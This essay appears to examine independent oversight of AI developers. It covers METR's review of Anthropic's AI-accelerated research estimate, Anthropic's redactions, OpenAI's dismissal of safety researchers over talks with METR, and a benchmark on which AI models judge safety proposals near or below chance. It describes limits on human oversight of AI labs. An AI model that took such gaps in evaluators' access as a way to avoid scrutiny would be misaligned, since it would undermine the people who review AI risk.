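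The other section was about AI speeding up AI research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly have passed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

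"Less than two" could mean 1.1 or 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, and the company has further duties once it is crossed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

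METR found the understatement by comparing the public report with the version Anthropic had kept private and doing some arithmetic. It didn't need tacit knowledge or interviews. Anthropic evidently knew about the uncertainty, since its staff had written it down. Outsiders with only the public report could have criticised the phrase as vague, but they could not have known how close to two the estimate was.

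### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR reviewed that section as part of a larger investigation and published both on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the acceleration itself instead of judging Anthropic's account of it. About two and a half full-time-equivalent people worked on this from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed around 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

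Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staffing data, employee surveys and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

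The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included other developers' models, it fell to 1.4.

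Unreleased models mattered to this analysis. The public models alone could be read as showing one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in Anthropic's pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out that reading, while Brinsa reports more cautiously that they made a lasting change look more plausible. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put the unreleased ones on the same timeline.

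In the interviews, researchers also described how the speed-up happened. One said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

| Source | What METR could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Public August report | Research was significantly faster, by a factor below two |
| Private August report | The estimate was close to two and might already exceed it |
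| Internal data | Benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast, and growth in training compute did not explain it |
| Employees | Where AI saved time, and how much they disagreed about its share of the credit |

Employees' estimates were a poor guide to the size of the effect. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff can be 12 times faster at their own work even if the company is only twice as fast. Suppose a project takes six days of coding and then five days of waiting for a training run. If coding becomes 12 times faster, it takes half a day, and the project takes five and a half days instead of 11.

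The data also didn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guessed about 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's speed has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the speed without AI would be 1.2. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this figure. Since the builders didn't know the right answer, no document could have supplied it.

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the statement, but Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

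### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could state its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

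The stated reason for the redactions is serious. A rival that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic had removed would know where to focus its effort, and faster progress everywhere is the danger the assessment was about. But a reader needs the same facts to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he argued the details were commercially sensitive as well as useful to other labs. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, though the company still let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion.

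Public readers now have to trust METR's judgement, a situation METR itself considered far from ideal. In 2025 METR described Anthropic's redactions as small and reasonable, but this time it recorded the company's reason for redacting without endorsing it. Withholding endorsement is about the strongest signal a reviewer can send about evidence it isn't allowed to describe.

The redactions need not apply to every reader. The NRC, for example, reads the unredacted versions of reactor reports. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but he endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version.

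### Employees as a source

Employees who feel free to talk can tell a reviewer things that aren't in any document. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had earlier worked on some of the first proposals for AI safety cases.

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed give different accounts of the dismissals in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating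 with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can want its staff to talk to METR and still object to what they share or how they share it. METR itself accepts confidentiality rules and signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic for the 2025 review. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without seeing the messages and the policies.

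The effect on other employees may be much the same whoever is right. Employees who aren't sure what they are allowed to say will probably tell an evaluator less, and their safest answer to a question is then a literal one, like those given to visitors at the early laser laboratories. METR's plan for checking Anthropic's answers in 2025 depended on employees being willing to contradict their employer in private.

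Under a firmer rule in force since 2020, US aircraft makers may not stop the employees who act for the FAA from talking to the agency. California's law protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it probably would not cover a conversation with METR, which is not an authority.

### Evaluators inside companies

METR worked at Anthropic by invitation. It got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check concerned how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and improving their safety. METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

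A reviewer with legal powers would have less to fear. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike the members of Boeing's in-house unit, they would not be company employees. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

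Being on site isn't enough by itself, because an inspector still has to think of comparing the log with the FSAR. The NRC has kept inspectors permanently at American reactors since the late 1970s, yet Millstone's operators went on unloading fuel early until 1991.

The government would also need enough people. METR's review of one section of one risk report took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 1,100 hours. The NRC spent more than 250,000 hours on NuScale's application, over 200 times as many, but it was deciding whether to approve a whole reactor design, while METR was studying one question. Even METR's narrower review took 11 weeks, and AI companies release new models every few months.

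Experts who can review these reports are also the people AI companies want to hire. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Government evaluators who spent years inside a company would presumably get such offers too and grow used to the company's way of seeing things.

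### How well reviewers judge a proposal

All of this assumes that a capable reviewer with the right information will judge it well. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested part of that assumption with *TASTE*, a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety proposals in which experts had labelled the better proposal in each pair. They estimated that human experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time, while the best AI model agreed 60% of the time.

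A score of 77% is not very high when guessing would score 50%. It means that a qualified person with both proposals in front of them disagrees with the label on nearly one pair in four. The labels are opinions, though, and choosing the better of two proposals is a different task from finding a fault in a safety case.

The score of 60% is close to guessing. If each pair counts once, it means about 55 correct out of 92, and a model choosing at random would do at least that well about one time in 25. It was also the highest score among several models, which makes a lucky result more likely. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check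 the answer, but that progress had not carried over to judging which safety proposal was better.

Using several reviewers should help, as Rushby recommended. If three experts each agree with the labels 77% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote would agree with the labels about 87% of the time. Three models that each agree 60% of the time would reach only 65%. But reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because people who trained in the same small field tend to overlook the same things, and copies of one model would overlook nearly all the same things.
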